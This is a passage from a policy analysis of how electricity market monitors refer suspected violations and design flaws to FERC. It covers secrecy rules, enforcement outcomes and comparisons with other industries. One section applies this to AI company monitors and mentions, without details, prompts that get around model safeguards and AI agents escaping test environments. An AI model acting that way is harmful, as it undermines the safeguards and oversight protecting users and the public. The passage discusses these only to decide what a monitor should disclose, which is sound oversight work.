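The most obvious drawback of making the monitor stop is that the investigation may lose its expertise. The monitor has watched the same companies bid for years and may see at once why an explanation is implausible. When FERC was considering whether to remove monitors from mitigation, ISO New England made the related argument that companies are less likely to experiment with new schemes if a skilled monitor is free to investigate unusual bids. FERC's staff can still use the monitor's knowledge by asking it questions or directing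 it to do further work. But the rule does not require them to ask, and a monitor that thinks they have misunderstood the case is not allowed to investigate further to show it.

Handing a case over can also add delay, because an investigator has to learn what the monitor already knows. Terra-Gen settled nearly four years after the monitor first contacted it. The duty to desist explains at most part of that time, because FERC would have had to establish the violations and agree on a penalty anyway. The conduct covered by the settlement ended in April 2022, about two months before the monitor's inquiry, so the case does not show harm continuing during the investigation.

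Other schemes may continue, and the monitor cannot order a company to stop. In the false outage example, buyers lose $37,500 and the company gains $12,000 for every hour the outage continues. If FERC eventually takes back the gain, that covers less than a third of the buyers' loss. FERC can add a penalty, but the prospect of one several years later may not persuade a company to stop now.

Two FERC commissioners, Suedeen Kelly and Jon Wellinghoff, raised this problem in a statement attached to the December 2006 order. PJM's tariff excused the monitor from referring a clear breach if PJM could apply a remedy that FERC had already accepted, but none of the parties had identified a tariff provision that met those conditions. The commissioners wanted FERC to consider adding some, because undesirable conduct is difficult to redress after the fact. Such provisions would reduce the harm from familiar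 offenses without giving the monitor power to punish anyone, but they would not help with a new scheme that the tariff doesn't yet cover.

The duty to desist can also give a monitor a reason to delay a referral. A referral means giving up control of the case, so an analyst who has spent months on a trader's bids has a reason to keep deciding that the information is not quite sufficient. The rule requires the monitor to refer a case immediately once it has enough information, but the monitor itself decides when it has enough. Outsiders would find it hard to show that a referral was late, especially as the monitor alone controls the analysis it created.

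A monitor that fears blame for missing a scandal has the opposite incentive, which is to refer a thin case and leave FERC responsible for whatever happens next. This wastes investigators' time and stops the monitor from asking the company a question that might have cleared it. The seven required items discourage such referrals to some extent, since the monitor has to identify the rule, the conduct and the consequences. The 2008 rule has no comparable check on late referrals. The 2005 protocols had a partial one. Mentioning an alleged breach of the Market Behavior Rules to enforcement staff started the 90-day clock, and the monitor then had to send any referral in time for staff to use it.

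## Referring design flaws and limiting who sees the details

Electricity buyers can pay too much even when nobody has broken a rule. Suppose a market lets plant owners change their offers until the day-ahead auction closes. If the market price falls short of a plant's final offer, buyers cover the difference, which is called uplift. Before the auction closes, the grid operator expects supply to be tight and orders a 100-megawatt plant to run for ten hours. The owner knows the plant will run whatever it charges, so it raises its offer from $60 per megawatt-hour to $90. At a market price of $50, that raises the uplift from $10,000 to $40,000.

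The owner has followed the tariff, and fining it would not stop other owners from doing the same. Buyers need a better uplift rule, such as one that pays the plant based on the offer it had in place when the operator ordered it to run. A market monitor that finds a flaw like this refers it to FERC under 18 CFR 35.28(g)(3)(v), which is separate from the protocol for suspected violations.

It can be hard to tell a design flaw from a violation. FERC's *2025 Report on Enforcement* (2025) describes a monitor that accused a grid operator of violating its tariff when it ordered some plants to run before the auction deadline and then paid them uplift on their updated offers. FERC's staff concluded that the operator had acted to keep the system reliable, and found no evidence that plant owners had changed their offers for any reason except their costs. After the staff began their inquiry, the operator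 opened a consultation on the practice and told them it planned to file a revised tariff. The staff closed the referral without an investigation, and the case will probably lead to a new rule.

### The design-flaw protocol

Both kinds of referral must be in writing, and in both cases the monitor may call FERC ahead of time. They differ on most other points:

| Point | Suspected violation | Design flaw |
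|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reason to believe that a Market Violation has occurred | Reason to believe that a flaw exists which a rule or tariff change could effectively remedy |
| Evidence | Enough credible information to justify an investigation | No stated minimum |
| Lead addressee | Director of the Office of Enforcement | Director of the Office of Energy Market Regulation |
| Copies | Director of the Office of Energy Market Regulation; General Counsel | Director of the Office of Enforcement; General Counsel |
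| Afterwards | Stop independent action and pass on related information | Keep FERC informed, with no duty to stop |
| Secrecy | Always non-public | Restricted only if wider knowledge could lead to exploitation |

The duty to refer a design flaw depends on whether new rules could fix it. If prices in a city are high because too few transmission lines reach it, a tariff change might not help, and the monitor could leave the problem to its regular reports. It makes sense that these referrals have no minimum standard of evidence, since a mistaken referral about a rule takes up some of FERC staff's time but does not put a company under investigation.

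The referral must include four items:

1. A detailed narrative of the flaw.
2. Its consequences for the market, including an estimate of the economic impact if the monitor knows it.
3. The rule or tariff changes that the monitor believes could remedy it.
4. Anything else the monitor considers relevant and helpful.

To refer the uplift flaw, the monitor would explain that owners can raise their offers after learning that the operator needs them, and that this cost buyers an extra $30,000 in one day. It would also have to propose a remedy, which violation referrals don't require, in this case making uplift depend on the earlier offer. The monitor wouldn't have to name the owner or a broken rule.

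After referring a design flaw, the monitor must tell FERC about new information on the flaw and its effects, and about any change in its views on the remedy. It must also report what it has recommended to the operator, market participants or state regulators, and what the operator has done in response, so FERC should hear about it if the operator ignores the problem.

The monitor may keep investigating because most of the reasons for the duty to desist do not apply. No one is accused, so no one has a reason to destroy records or rehearse an explanation, and the monitor is not duplicating an enforcement case. Evaluating market rules is also one of the monitor's core functions, and a duty to stop would interrupt that work whenever it found a flaw.

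The same events can require both kinds of referral. In *The FERC Enforcement Process*, Murphy, Hettenbach and Olson (2014), three attorneys in FERC's enforcement office, stress that conduct can be market manipulation without violating a tariff. Manipulation requires intent or at least recklessness. If the plant's owner had also deceived the operator to get the early order, the monitor would have to refer the owner and stop investigating that deception, while continuing to study the uplift rule. That would be awkward because the owner's offers are evidence in both matters. The regulation does not specify how to separate the two, but FERC's staff could expressly direct the monitor to continue investigating.

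### When the monitor must restrict circulation

A monitor normally sends its recommendations to state regulators and market participants as well as to the grid operator and FERC. Doing so with the uplift flaw would tell every plant owner how to get paid more. FERC therefore requires the monitor to send its findings and recommendations only to the grid operator and FERC if it believes that wider distribution "could lead to exploitation." The monitor must then explain why it should not share them more widely "at that time." The regulation repeats this limit under the core function of evaluating rules, so it applies whether or not the monitor has made a formal referral.

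The monitor must limit who sees the details of a flaw if it believes that publishing them could lead to exploitation. This is a low threshold, since the monitor only has to believe that exploitation is possible. An operator cannot trigger the limit by objecting to publication, and the limit does not cover findings that would only embarrass the operator or hurt a company's share price.

A referral must be in writing, so the explanation in it will be too. The phrase "at that time" implies that the restriction is temporary, and the reason for it disappears once the operator closes the loophole. However, the regulation sets no end date and does not require the monitor to reconsider the restriction.

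Some flaws are already common knowledge among traders. If most plant owners have been raising their offers for a year, publishing the flaw would teach them little. Keeping it secret would stop customers from learning why they are paying more. A monitor would find it hard to justify restricting such a finding in writing, which is a good reason to require a written justification for any restriction.

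### Other secrecy rules

Three other rules also keep market information from the public, for different reasons:

| Rule | What it keeps secret | Main reason | What can end the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted circulation | A design flaw and the proposed remedy | Someone could exploit the flaw | The danger of exploitation passes |
| Non-public referral | An accusation, including the fact that it exists | The accused may be innocent | FERC authorizes disclosure |
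| Secrecy of investigations | What FERC obtains and how its investigation proceeds | Disclosure could harm the people involved or the investigation | FERC authorizes disclosure, a formal case makes the material public, or freedom-of-information law requires its release |
| Masking of bids | Who made each bid | Bids reveal trading strategies | The operator may propose a date for revealing names |

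Part 1b of FERC's *General Rules* governs investigations and binds FERC and its staff. FERC's policy is to withhold the name of anyone who requests an investigation unless the law requires disclosure or disclosure would help the investigation. A company that has to hand over documents can ask FERC to keep parts of them confidential. The company must supply a second copy with those parts removed and cite a specific legal ground for confidentiality. If FERC rejects the claim, it must give the company at least five days' notice before publishing the material.

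FERC still publishes summaries of closed cases in its annual enforcement report, without naming the companies, so that others can learn what the staff consider acceptable.

### Whether the accused should see the referral

Part 1b does not entitle a company to see the monitor's referral. In a formal investigation, a witness can ask to see FERC's order opening it, but needs approval to keep a copy.

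In *Energy Associations' White Paper on FERC Enforcement*, Applebaum and Brecher (2019), lawyers writing for five trade associations of gas and electricity companies, asked FERC to give companies the referral with confidential information removed. They pointed out that companies often already know about the referral because monitors tend to make inquiries first. FERC's instruction to preserve records may mention only "market manipulation" or a tariff violation, so the company has to guess which trades or employees matter. If the monitor has misunderstood something, the company could clear it up early instead of spending years answering requests. Where FERC has a reason to withhold the referral, the lawyers wanted it to describe the monitor's concerns in as much detail as possible.

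FERC's staff had sometimes objected that a company could use such information to invent an explanation. Applebaum and Brecher replied that the staff have often disproved false explanations. This shows that the staff catch some of them, but nobody can count the ones they miss.

Murphy and colleagues had defended FERC's procedures five years earlier, in reply to an article with similar complaints. They argued mainly that an investigation only gathers facts and does not decide anyone's legal rights, so a company cannot expect the disclosures it would get in a trial. The Constitution does not even require an agency to tell a company that it is under investigation. They added that companies can send the staff evidence at any time, and that FERC discloses more than comparable agencies before it brings a case. If the staff provisionally find a violation, they usually explain why in a letter that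 often runs to dozens of pages. The company can respond to that letter, again before the staff recommend a formal case, and again if FERC opens one.

The bank Barclays used all three opportunities. It and four of its former traders submitted more than 850 pages. But the staff had opened that investigation in 2007 and did not send their 63-page letter until June 2011. Companies do eventually learn the case against them, but the trade associations' complaint about timing is still fair. Under FERC's *Enforcement of Statutes, Orders, Rules, and Regulations* (2024), the staff can now start settlement talks, a later stage of the process, at their own discretion, although FERC must still approve any settlement.

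The more serious problem is that the company may not see evidence in its favor. Applebaum and Brecher give the example of a trader accused of deliberately selling too cheaply at $3.90. The accusation would look much weaker if the trader had first offered to sell at $4.00 and found no buyer. In 2009, FERC adopted a policy of disclosing evidence that tends to clear the accused, which its *Enforcement Resources* still lists. But Murphy and colleagues note that staff search only the material they have received. They do not have to search the monitor's files, because the monitor is an outside party. The policy also does not cover opinions.

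None of the seven items required in a violation referral specifically covers facts that favor the company, so a monitor could refer the $3.90 sale and leave the failed $4.00 offer in its own database. The monitor must pass on related information it learns later, but that duty does not clearly cover what it already knew. Requiring the monitor to include facts that favor the company would fix this without showing the company the whole referral. FERC could also tell the company which rule, dates and conduct are at issue as soon as it has secured the records, and hold back the monitor's analysis until it has questioned the main witnesses.

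### Public reports and the Saracen case

Most of what a monitor learns about a market is meant for publication. Its quarterly and annual reports may describe a harmful practice without accusing anyone.

The Southwest Power Pool's monitor did this in August 2015. The practice involved transmission congestion rights, which pay their holder according to the difference in power prices between two points on the grid. Some pairs of points are electrically equivalent, so moving power between them uses no transmission capacity, and no physical limit applies to how many rights the auction can award. The tariff banned bids on such pairs because traders could otherwise collect "infinite or near-infinite quantities" of rights for nothing, and even a tiny price difference could then become expensive.

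According to National Law Review's *FERC Notice of Alleged Violation Foreshadowed by Market Monitor Report* (2016), an article by the law firm Bracewell, the grid operator had been publishing a list of banned pairs and removing the forbidden bids from its auction. The monitor reported that traders were still submitting them despite the ban, and recommended that the operator block them systematically. On May 6, 2016, more than eight months later, FERC's staff publicly alleged that Saracen Energy Midwest had made such bids between August 2014 and March 2015.

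The alleged bids ended about five months before the report appeared, so the report can't have given Saracen the idea for them. The timing also doesn't prove that the report led to the case. Bracewell notes that monitors' reports often come after a referral or an investigation, and FERC may already have been looking into Saracen. But other traders could learn from the report that the monitor was watching for these bids, and Bracewell advised companies to read such reports for that reason.

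Publication was also fairly safe here because the operator's own list already identified the banned pairs. Publishing a list of pairs that the operator had overlooked would have been riskier. In that case, the monitor could still have reported publicly that the ban was failing and sent the list only to the operator and FERC.

Saracen's name became public because of a policy FERC adopted in 2011. Under that policy, FERC published a short notice naming the company, the rule and the alleged conduct once its staff had authority to negotiate a settlement. Applebaum and Brecher criticized these notices for damaging companies before FERC had decided whether there was a case, and FERC ended the policy in 2019.

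### How secrecy can bury a flaw

The operator is always allowed to receive a restricted finding, even when it wrote the flawed rule and would prefer not to admit it. State regulators and customers, who might press for a change, do not receive the finding. FERC is the main protection against the operator leaving the flaw unfixed, because it learns of the flaw independently and the monitor must report what the operator does. But FERC may have other priorities, and no deadline forces it to act. Only people who already know the restricted details are certain to read the monitor's reason for withholding them.

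Secrecy about violations can also shield an operator. FERC staff investigated a grid operator that had initially failed to give its monitor certain documents, and found no evidence that the failure was deliberate. The operator later produced the documents and said it would improve communication with the monitor. FERC's summary of the investigation does not name the operator, so the operator's customers can't tell from it whether their own monitor had trouble getting information.

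Keeping a flaw secret can also make it harder to fix. Grid operators usually consult market participants before they change a tariff, and those participants include the companies that could exploit the flaw. In the uplift case that FERC closed, the operator's consultation would have drawn attention to the issue before any new rule took effect. An operator could shorten this period of exposure by drafting a remedy before it consults anyone.

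The software industry handles a similar problem through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who discovers a security flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, gives the maker time to fix it, and then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and companies handle them, normally allows 45. The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, and users eventually learn about the flaw even if the maker does nothing.

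FERC's rule has no such deadline, and copying the 90 days exactly would be risky. Software users can install a patch or turn off a vulnerable program, but electricity customers could do little to protect themselves from a published loophole, which traders could use at once. A tariff change also needs FERC's approval, which the operator does not control. It would be better to set a fixed review date, on which the monitor must either publish the finding or give FERC a new reason to withhold it. In the meantime, the monitor could publish the number of restricted findings and how long each had been open.

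### Sorting sensitive details about AI

A monitor at an AI company could hold details more dangerous than an uplift loophole, along with many that the company would merely prefer to keep private. FERC's test of whether someone could exploit the information helps separate the two. The table applies this test to five types of detail.

| Detail | Example | Reason to withhold it | Suitable treatment |
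|---|---|---|---|
| Working misuse method | A prompt that gets a model to give instructions for a weapon | Exploitation | Restrict it |
| Security weakness | A way for an AI agent to escape its test environment | Exploitation, at least until the company fixes it | Restrict it, with a review date |
| Trade secret | An unpublished training technique | Usually only commercial interest | Show it to the authority if relevant, and omit it from public reports |
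| Personal data | A user's name and conversations | Privacy, and sometimes exploitation | Remove it unless the authority needs it |
| Embarrassing fact | Managers released a model after it failed a safety test | None under this test | Publish it, unless an investigation requires secrecy |

Commercial interest can justify leaving a trade secret out of a public report, but it is a poor reason to withhold the secret from the receiving authority. FERC's procedure for confidential documents would work well here. The company would mark each passage it wants to protect and give a specific legal ground for it, instead of declaring the whole report confidential.

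Many documents contain several types of detail. A description of the filter that blocks dangerous requests may be a trade secret and also show an attacker how to get past it. A report that managers ignored a failed test may include the prompts that made the model fail. The monitor can restrict the prompts and still publish what the managers did. If it restricted the whole document, a company could keep almost any embarrassing finding secret by including something dangerous with it.

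Some details also stay dangerous longer than others. Once the company has blocked a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, publishing the prompt may do little harm, unless it also works on other models. Weapon instructions that the prompt produced remain dangerous after the fix. Setting a date to reconsider publication therefore makes sense for the prompt but could be reckless for the instructions, which the monitor may never be able to publish.

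FERC's list of permitted recipients would also need to change. A trader who learns about a market loophole is mainly someone who might exploit it, so the rule can exclude all traders. But another AI developer may need the details to fix the same weakness in its own model, and the owner of an outside computer system that an agent could break into may need them to secure it. In software disclosure, a coordinator can already warn several affected companies before anyone publishes the flaw. An AI monitor would need similar permission, limited to what each recipient needs for its own repairs.

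Under FERC's rule, the monitor decides whether a design flaw is too dangerous to share widely. If an AI company made this decision about findings on its own conduct, it could easily mistake embarrassing findings for dangerous ones. There are already disputes over what outside AI evaluators may publish, and AI statutes have their own confidentiality rules. A monitor could still record why it withheld each detail.

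## What the regulator does with a referral

Once a market monitor sends a referral and stops its own inquiry, the outcome depends on FERC. FERC staff close most of their investigations without seeking a penalty. A penalty can take years, and FERC may never collect the money.

### From referral to penalty

A referral goes to FERC's Office of Enforcement, which became the Office of Enforcement and Regulatory Accounting in August 2025. The office's investigators also get leads from grid operators, other agencies, whistleblowers, a telephone hotline and companies that report themselves. They do not have to open an investigation into any of these. Under FERC's 2008 enforcement policy, they consider factors such as how serious the conduct was, how detailed the allegation is and whether they could build a sufficient case. A monitor's referral is likely to be detailed, since it must identify the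 company, the dates, the rule and the conduct.

In its 2025 enforcement report, FERC describes what happens after the staff open an investigation:

1. The staff gather and review the facts. They may close the case at this point and tell the company so.
2. If they find a violation that deserves a sanction, they give the company their preliminary findings, along with evidence they obtained from third parties. The company can respond, and the staff may investigate further and change their findings.
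3. If they still want a sanction, they ask the director of enforcement for authority to negotiate a settlement. FERC's commissioners must approve the result, which stays private until they do.
4. If negotiations fail, the staff can ask the commissioners for an order to show cause, after giving the company another chance to respond. The order publicly directs the company to explain why it did not commit a violation and should not pay.
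5. The commissioners decide the case as neutral judges. The investigators now argue one side, and only staff who had no part in the investigation may advise the commissioners.
6. If the company does not pay, FERC has to sue. In electricity cases, a company can choose to have a federal district court examine the facts and the law afresh.

The monitor has no set role in any of these steps. FERC's staff can ask it for help, but the description includes no requirement that they tell the monitor what they decided or why. A monitor that never learns why its referrals failed will struggle to write better ones, although informal conversations with the staff may provide some of this information.

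### Why the staff close a case

FERC gives three grounds for closing an investigation without action: the staff found no violation, they lacked the evidence to prove one, or the violation did not deserve a sanction. Any of these could apply to the made-up company that reported its $20 plant as broken. Its engineers might show the staff a cracked turbine blade, which would mean there was no violation. The staff might find that the plant could have run but find no record of who decided to report it as broken or what they knew. Or the plant might really have failed, and a clerk entered the wrong hour for its return to service, which the staff might consider too minor to sanction.

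The uplift referral described earlier ended on the first ground, before the staff opened an investigation. The monitor had correctly noticed costly behavior but, in the staff's view, had misread the operator's reason for it, which was reliability. The staff found no evidence that the operator that failed to give its monitor some documents had done so intentionally.

Both outcomes depended partly on motive, which a monitor can rarely establish from market data. Motive may become harder to establish as traders hand decisions to software. FERC's 2026 enforcement report, issued on November 19, includes its first guidance on AI in energy trading. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026), relying on AI is no defense to a charge of manipulation. FERC expects to judge intent partly by how people trained and supervised the system,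 and it recommends that companies keep the prompts and instructions they used. A market monitor can see the system's bids but has no right to the prompts, so these cases will depend even more on FERC's power to demand records.

If a case exposes a vague or ambiguous market rule, FERC's enforcement staff can raise their concerns with senior managers in the offices that handle market regulation, legal advice and economics. A referral can therefore lead to a better rule even if FERC closes the investigation without establishing a violation. This process is internal, and FERC does not describe any duty to tell the monitor about it.

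### The counts

The table compares FERC's fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) with the previous two years, using FERC's summaries for 2023 and 2024.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations opened | 19 | 30 | 24 |
| Investigations closed without action | 9 | 10 | 17 |
| Settlements approved | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Settlements that resolved investigations | 9 | 11 | 11 |
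| Penalties and repaid profits from those settlements | $33.4 million | $78.58 million | $36.57 million |

In 2025 the staff closed 17 investigations without action and settled 11, so about three in five of these ended with no sanction. This is consistent with FERC's statement that most investigations do. Penalties rose from $16.68 million in 2024 to $22.84 million in 2025, while repaid profits fell. The yearly totals depend heavily on a few large cases, and the lower total in 2025 does not mean that enforcement became half as strict.

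Nine of the 11 investigations settled in 2025 arose in regions with a market monitor, including five in PJM's region. In one, FERC's staff alleged that a forced outage at a power station had been misclassified as maintenance. In another, two affiliated companies allegedly held back part of a plant's output to run their own cryptocurrency mining operations. A monitor is well placed to notice such conduct, but a case's region does not show who reported it.

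Skucas (2026) reports in *What 2025 Enforcement Actions Show About FERC's Priorities* that market monitors made 22 referrals in fiscal 2025 and that 16 of them (73 percent) led to further inquiry. Skucas is a lawyer summarizing FERC's report, and further inquiry may mean less than a formal investigation, so this figure isn't a reliable success rate. Even if all 16 referrals became investigations that year, at least eight of the 24 new investigations must have come from other sources or from earlier referrals.

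A rate of 73 percent suggests that FERC's staff take monitors' referrals seriously, but it does not show that monitors refer the right number of cases. A monitor could achieve an excellent rate by waiting until it was almost certain, and so miss or delay many real violations, while one that referred every suspicion would have a poor rate but might miss very little. To tell whether a monitor with a high rate is careful or too cautious, FERC would need to know how many violations nobody referred, and no such count exists. FERC could estimate it by having its staff closely examine a random sample of bids that neither the monitor nor FERC had flagged.

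The counts also cannot show how much misconduct monitors prevent. That would require a comparison with similar markets that have no monitor, but every grid operator that FERC approves must have one. Comparing today's markets with those of the 1990s would not help much, because the rules, the companies and FERC's powers have changed.

### FERC's own surveillance

FERC also monitors trading itself. Its Division of Analytics and Surveillance runs automated screens on trading data, and analysts review what the screens flag. According to FERC's overview of its work in western markets, grid operators typically submit data within a week of the trading. FERC keeps the screens secret, presumably so that traders cannot design schemes to avoid them.

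In fiscal 2025, the division reported these results:

| | Electricity | Natural gas |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance reviews | 1,920 | 1,780 |
| Inquiries opened | 36 | 24 |
| Cases sent to FERC's investigators | 10 | 1 |

Only about one in 190 electricity reviews reached the investigators. This rate isn't comparable to the monitors' 73 percent, because a surveillance review is an early look at something odd, while monitors make a referral after doing their own sorting. Nobody has published how many odd bids the monitors looked at before they chose 22 matters to refer. It is fairer to compare the monitors' referrals with the cases that the surveillance division sends to the investigators. Monitors supplied 22 electricity cases, about twice as many as the 10 from FERC's own screens.

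The two sources may also overlap. If a monitor and a FERC screen both notice the same trader, either could have led to the case on its own, and the counts do not show how often this happens. But the two probably also find different things, because a screen can apply the same test to every region, while a monitor's staff may know that a particular plant usually breaks down in hot weather. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Releases Enforcement Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), another law firm's summary, predicts that monitors' referrals will remain a solid source of new investigations.

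The surveillance division continues to help after a case reaches the investigators, and it gave analytical support to about 70 investigations in fiscal 2025. FERC can therefore take over a monitor's case without depending on the monitor to interpret the data, so the monitor's duty to desist disrupts an investigation less than it would at a regulator with no analysts of its own.

### How long a case takes

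Mondaq's *FERC Approves Settlement Penalizing Crypto Mining Company For Violating NYISO Interconnection Rules* describes how Digi Power, a cryptocurrency mining company, bought a 55-megawatt power plant in New York and connected its mining computers there without submitting the proposal that the grid operator's tariff requires. The proposal would have allowed engineers to check whether the new demand could endanger the grid. Demand at the site rose to about 30 megawatts, and the local utility, National Grid, warned Digi Power twice before the company disconnected its computers.

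The alleged violation lasted from February to April 2022. Potomac Economics, the New York monitor, referred it in July 2024, and FERC approved a $45,000 settlement on August 3, 2026, in which Digi Power neither admitted nor denied the violation. The referral came about 27 months after the conduct had ended, and FERC took about 25 months to resolve it, so a deadline for FERC would have addressed less than half of the delay. The utility had stopped the problem long before the monitor or FERC acted, because it could threaten to cut off the power.

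| Case | Counting from | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digi Power | Referral, July 2024 | Settlement, August 2026 | About 2 years 1 month |
| Terra-Gen | Referral, after a September 2022 report | Settlement, April 2026 | At most about 3 years 7 months |
| American Efficient | Start of investigation, May 2021 | Penalty order, April 2026 | About 4 years 11 months |

These cases all ended in a penalty, so they are not a fair sample of referrals. The staff might dismiss a weak referral within weeks. But the cases do show that a referral is a poor way to stop ongoing harm, even when the monitor is right and the regulator agrees.

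### American Efficient

The largest of these cases by far involved American Efficient, a company based in Durham, North Carolina. It sold energy efficiency in capacity markets, where grid operators pay companies to guarantee that there will be enough power in the future. Power plants can offer to generate more power. Under the rules at the time, other companies could offer to reduce demand by getting efficient light bulbs, refrigerators or insulation into homes, since reducing demand by a megawatt helps as much as generating another megawatt.

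A reduction in demand is much harder to verify than a power plant's output, which can be metered. An efficient light bulb saves the grid the same amount of power whether a company's program persuaded someone to buy it or the buyer would have chosen it anyway. When a company collects payments for bulbs that people would have bought anyway, electricity customers pay for savings the program didn't cause.

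According to National Law Review's *FERC Imposes $1.1 Billion Penalty for Alleged ‘Brazen’ Capacity Market Fraud* (2026), American Efficient and its affiliates entered these markets in 2014. The monitors of PJM and MISO both referred the matter, and FERC's investigation dates from May 2021. In April 2026 the commissioners unanimously ordered six affiliated companies to return nearly $410 million in profits, plus interest, and pay a $722 million penalty. The order had three separate legal grounds:

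- The companies did not own or legally control the demand reductions they sold, as the PJM and MISO tariffs required.
- Their program was not designed to reduce energy use, which those tariffs also required.
- Their conduct was market manipulation under the Federal Power Act and FERC's own rule.

The first two grounds are tariff violations. A court that agreed with either could rule against the company without finding that it committed fraud, though the court might not uphold the full penalty.

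The investigation took nearly five years. If the monitors' referrals prompted it, the delay from referral to order was even longer. The investigation began about seven years after the companies entered the markets. It is hard to blame any one body for those seven years without knowing when each monitor first had enough information to refer. But the delay suggests that close monitoring did not quickly expose a very large alleged fraud that depended more on paperwork than on unusual bids.

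American Efficient challenged FERC's authority to decide the case. It argued that the process violated the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees jury trials in many civil cases, and Article III of the Constitution, which gives judicial power to the courts. The argument drew on *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that the federal securities regulator could not use its in-house judges to impose civil penalties for fraud. FERC replied that its process was different because the company had chosen a prompt penalty decision followed by a fresh review in federal court. On November 24, 2025, a federal court in North Carolina refused to halt the proceedings, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Enforcement*.

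That refusal allowed FERC to issue its order but left open whether the company had done anything wrong. According to Baker Botts, only a federal court can give a final ruling on market manipulation unless the company settles, and the company can ask for a jury. The $1.1 billion order is therefore FERC's conclusion, and American Efficient could still contest it.

The company filed for bankruptcy in July 2026 (Sorg, 2026, *North Carolina Energy Company Accused of Fraud Files for Bankruptcy*). It estimated its liabilities at $1 billion to $10 billion, according to Law360's *NC Energy Efficiency Aggregator Hits Ch. 11 After $1B Penalty*. FERC may now have to compete with other creditors for whatever the company has left.

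### Collecting the money

In an earlier case, FERC expects to receive only about $25,000 of the roughly $20 million it ordered Powhatan Energy Fund to pay. The 2015 order imposed a $16.8 million penalty and required the fund to give up nearly $3.5 million in profits. FERC had found that in 2010 the fund made offsetting trades that carried no economic risk, solely to collect a payment that PJM made to traders. Powhatan fought the order in court for years and filed for bankruptcy in 2022. In 2023 a court entered judgment for the full amount after the bankruptcy trustee stopped defending the case.

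FERC can move faster when nobody contests the case. In December 2024 it ordered the company Ketchup Caddy and its owner, Philip Mango, to pay penalties for registering electricity customers in a MISO program without their knowledge. Neither answered FERC's lawsuit, and a court entered judgments totaling about $28.6 million in October 2025, less than 11 months after the order. A judgment against a company that does not appear in court may still be hard to collect.

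FERC can return penalties even after collecting them. RTO Insider's *FERC Office of Enforcement*, a page of news summaries, reports that FERC approved the return of $13.6 million in penalties to BP in a case about natural gas prices after a 2008 hurricane. The announced size of a penalty is therefore a poor measure of what a referral achieved. A monitor's supporters would do better to count the money buyers got back and the schemes that stopped.

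### When FERC closes a case or does nothing

A referral does not oblige FERC to open a case, and under its confidentiality rules the public may never learn that it declined. The monitor can refer new instances of the conduct and describe the problem in its public reports, but it cannot appeal the staff's decision. Outsiders usually cannot sue over a closed investigation either, because American courts generally let agencies decide whom to pursue.

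A dispute over a 2015 MISO capacity auction shows one way around this. In an area covering much of southern Illinois, the auction price rose from $16.75 per megawatt-day to $150. The consumer group Public Citizen, the Illinois attorney general and others filed complaints with FERC, alleging that the power company Dynegy had manipulated the auction. FERC opened an investigation, but closed it in 2019 with little explanation and ruled that the auction's prices were just and reasonable.

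Public Citizen went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled in *Public Citizen v. FERC* (2021) that FERC had not adequately explained its decision, but did not order FERC to punish Dynegy. The court could review the decision because customers had complained about the price they paid, and FERC had to rule on those complaints whatever it did about the investigation. If FERC had received only a confidential referral, there would probably have been no ruling for a court to review.

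The court sent the case back to FERC. RTO Insider describes a finding that Dynegy had manipulated the auction's prices and reports that FERC ordered hearing and settlement procedures nearly a decade after the auction. The complaints kept the case going after FERC had closed its investigation, but they did not get customers a quick resolution.

### The monitor's right to complain

A market monitor can also file a public complaint. FERC recognized the monitor's right to do so in a 2019 order concerning PJM, and in December 2019 it denied a complaint from the monitor. Filing a complaint therefore gets the monitor an answer from the commissioners, though they may disagree with the monitor.

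A complaint differs from a referral in several ways:

| Point | Referral of a violation | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see it | FERC's staff and commissioners | The public, apart from any confidential parts |
| Who must make the case | FERC's staff, if they investigate | The monitor |
| What FERC must do | Nothing specific | Issue a decision |
| Whether a court can review the result | Usually not, if FERC declines to act | Yes, after a request for rehearing |

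A complaint works best when the evidence is already in the grid operator's data, as it often is for a design flaw, because the monitor has to prove its case in the complaint. In the uplift example, the monitor could do this from the auction records, without anyone's emails.

A referral alone does not start the period for which buyers can receive refunds. Under the Federal Power Act, that period can start only when someone files a complaint against the unfair rule or FERC opens a formal proceeding on it. If the uplift flaw cost $30,000 a day and the monitor waited 100 days for FERC to respond to a private referral, buyers could lose the chance to recover $3 million.

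But traders could learn from a public complaint how to use a loophole that is still open, which restricted circulation is meant to prevent. The monitor can ask FERC to keep the sensitive parts confidential. It could also wait until the operator has temporarily blocked the loophole, but the refund date would then be later.

Complaints are less suited to suspected misconduct. A monitor that has referred a trader must keep the referral private and stop independent action on the matter. The 2008 rule does not specify whether filing a complaint about the same conduct counts as independent action, though it plausibly does. Anyone else who knows enough can still complain. The Illinois customers did, but they could see that the price had jumped. Customers are much less likely to notice a battery that goes out of service whenever it is due to buy expensive power.

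## Monitors with more or less power to investigate

A market monitor may inquire until it has enough information to refer a matter to the regulator, and then it must stop. Monitors in other industries have more or less power to investigate. NASA collects safety reports from pilots and investigates almost none of them. A futures exchange can search its members' records and punish members. Banks, trading firms and company auditors fall between these two.

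### Aviation: reports without names

The Aviation Safety Reporting System takes voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and anyone else who sees an actual or potential safety problem. *NASA ASRS Reports*, by the pilots' association AOPA, traces the reporting system to a 1974 airline crash that revealed how little information the different parts of the aviation system shared with each other.

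The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and disciplines pilots, funds the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA runs it. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA has this role because people would report more to someone other than their regulator.

Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA's staff can use to call with questions. They then time-stamp the strip and return it as a receipt, without keeping a copy, and delete anything else that might identify the reporter or anyone named in the report. If the problem is urgent, they alert the FAA after removing the identities.

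NASA refers reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, with the names still attached. It tells people not to send it either kind of report.

For everything else, the FAA promises not to seek the reports or use them in enforcement. It can still act on what it learns elsewhere. Suppose a pilot drifts 500 feet from the assigned altitude and a controller notices. The FAA may find that the pilot broke the rules, even if the pilot has reported the mistake to NASA. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

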